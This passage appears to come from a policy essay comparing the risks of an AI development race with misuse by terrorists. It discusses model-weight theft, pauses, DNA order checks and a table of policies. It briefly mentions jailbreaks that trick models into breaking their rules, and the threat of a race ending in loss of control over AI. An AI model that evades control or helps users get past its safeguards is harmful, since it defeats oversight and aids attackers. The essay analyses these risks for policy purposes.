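| Halve the danger from the race and stop nine in ten malicious actors | 4.4% |

The race is the larger cause in this example, but a government may still reduce risk more by starting with malicious actors. If it could reduce the danger from the race by only a fifth, it would remove 2 points, while stopping half of the malicious actors would remove 2.5.

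The example also assumes that a change in one danger leaves the other as it was. In practice, each affects the other.

### How a race can help malicious actors

A developer in a race may spend too little on protecting its models from theft, and racing also makes models more attractive to steal. One expert in the Delphi study said that if a model costs a trillion dollars to train, hacking the company is much cheaper than training one. The most capable thieves probably work for governments, but a government that steals a model may not keep its copy safe.

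Competition can make companies more or less willing to release their models' weights. A company that is behind can win users by giving its weights away, but this also gives terrorists a model that nobody can take back. A company that expects its model to decide the race has good reason to keep the weights private. A commercial race in which many companies are behind therefore probably creates a greater risk of misuse than a secretive race between two states, although the secretive race is more likely to lead to war.

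A race also leaves less time to prepare defences. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk for this reason. For example, governments might need two years to make every DNA supplier check its orders. If open models that could help beginners make viruses were three years away, the checks would be ready a year early, but if a race cut that to 18 months, they would be six months late.

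The biosecurity survey allows a rough estimate of the risk such a delay would add. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 per cent. With DNA checks, closed weights and better protection against users who trick models into breaking their rules, they put it at 0.4 per cent. Six months without these safeguards would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk, and five years would add about 4.

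### How fear of malicious actors can feed a race

Companies have good reason to hide some of their work from terrorists, because a report that explains exactly how a model helped with work on a virus could be useful to an attacker. But rivals may notice only that the company has become more secretive, and firms find it harder to trust one another's restraint when each can hide its progress.

Fear of misuse is also an argument for leaving powerful AI to a few companies that governments can watch closely. That would make malicious customers easier to catch, but concentrating power could itself be dangerous. The experts in the Delphi study gave the concentration of power an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, slightly more than competition, and an 11 per cent chance even with mitigations. If governments were going to let only three companies build such models, every company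 would also have a strong reason to race for a place.

Some leading developers may conclude that they have to race for defensive reasons, so that a careful developer builds the strongest model first and uses it to repair software and design vaccines before terrorists catch up. This plan fails if the developers behind them speed up too. If open models stay eight months behind the leader, a race that produces defensive tools a year earlier also gives terrorists their model a year earlier, and defenders still have eight months to use the tools.

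Measures against misuse can look like attempts to get ahead in the AI race. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. As with the chip rules, officials in Beijing had to guess the motive, and they may assume the main target was foreign competitors rather than terrorists.

A rogue actor could also set off a crisis between states if a government blamed a rival for a criminal group's attack on its power grid. The criminals would need far less skill to do this than to kill a million people themselves.

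### If only the leaders slow down

A pause by the most careful developers could leave the world less prepared for misuse. Suppose open models are eight months behind the leaders, and the leaders pause for six months while the open developers carry on, so the gap shrinks to two months. When the leaders resume and discover a new dangerous ability, society has only two months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

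The pause would not speed up the open developers, so terrorists would not get a dangerous model earlier. They might get it later, because followers learn by copying the leaders. The leaders could also use the six months to prepare defences against abilities they had already found. But if they paused for more than eight months, less careful developers would overtake them, and the most capable model in the world might then have weak safeguards.

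### Probability, worst case and warning time

Which risk is more probable seems to depend on the number of deaths used as the threshold. At one million deaths, the estimates are too close and too uncertain to rank the two, because a rogue actor would need only one successful epidemic to kill that many people. At 800 million, the forecasts suggest that competition is the greater risk, because a large nuclear war could kill that many people and few small groups could.

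The worst outcomes of a race are probably also worse than those of an attack by a rogue actor. A race could end in a loss of control over AI from which humanity might never recover. A terrorist's pathogen might kill billions of people, but most governments would be trying to stop it, whereas if a race led to war, they would be fighting one another. A malicious person could also release an AI system that nobody controls, but only after a developer had built one powerful enough to be a threat.

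Neither risk clearly gives more warning. Governments can watch a race build up for years, but an accident or an intelligence explosion might leave them only days to respond. They may know nothing of a terrorist's plans until people fall ill, but an epidemic usually takes weeks or months to spread. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That is plausible for misuse, since most attackers fail at first, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, where the first serious failure might be too large to recover from.

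### How many actors, and how easy to reduce

About ten companies build frontier AI, and the American and Chinese governments could regulate nearly all of them. Nobody knows how many people would like to commit mass murder, and even tiny chances of success add up if enough of them try. But governments can regulate the AI developers and DNA suppliers that attackers depend on. In the Delphi study, experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the main responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, so mostly the same organisations would have to act to reduce either risk.

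The study also suggests that the risk from competition is easier to reduce. With pragmatic mitigations, its figure fell by nearly 60 per cent, compared with a little over 40 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues caution that a higher figure may fall more simply because it has further to fall. That cannot explain this difference, because the figure for competition started lower and still fell slightly more in absolute terms.

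However, the question assumed that companies and governments would make an effort, and a race is dangerous mainly because each of them fears making that effort alone. The researchers did not ask how likely such an effort was or which measures would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which developers race despite fearing a catastrophe. One expert in the Delphi study thought companies could make the race less intense with a little coordination, perhaps through a jointly owned insurer, but was less certain about competition between countries.

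The risk from misuse is easier to reduce without everyone's agreement than the risk from competition. A country that makes its DNA suppliers check their orders gets some protection even if other countries don't, although attackers may buy abroad. The safeguards in the biosecurity survey would undo nearly nine tenths of the risk that AI added in that scenario. But one of those safeguards was keeping model weights closed, and the United States cannot close the leading Chinese models on its own. Reducing misuse that much would therefore also require some agreement between the main competitors.

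### Policies that serve both ends, and where they conflict

| Policy | Effect on malicious actors | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on DNA orders | Harder to get materials | Very little, because no AI developer falls behind |
| Better security for model weights | Harder to steal a model | A leader can slow down with less fear of theft, but rivals may see less of its work |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Faster warning of attacks | Less risk that one government wrongly blames the other |
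| Binding limit on the speed of development | More time to prepare defences | Slows every developer it covers |
| Closed weights for the strongest models | Fewer models without safeguards | Protects the current leaders, so companies that are behind may resist |
| Limits on chip exports | Little effect on people who use existing models | Slow a rival but increase its suspicion |

Checks on DNA orders are probably the easiest measure to start with, because they do not require any developer to slow down or reveal secrets. A binding limit on development speed could do more, but only if it covered the developers of open models. If it applied to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to DeepSeek, it would have much the same drawbacks as a pause by the leaders alone.

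Reassuring a rival and preventing misuse conflict most over information, because what inspectors reveal to the rival could also help an attacker misuse the models. Inspectors trusted by both governments could avoid this by telling the rival only whether a developer had kept to the agreed limits, and telling the developer privately about any dangerous abilities they found.

Companies can also give defenders early access to a strong model. If hospitals and power companies got it three months before the public, they could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software before most attackers had anything similar. But if every organisation with early access were American, the Chinese government might suspect that the United States was also using the model to prepare attacks. Giving Chinese hospitals the same access could ease that suspicion, but would also give the Chinese government an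 early look at the model.
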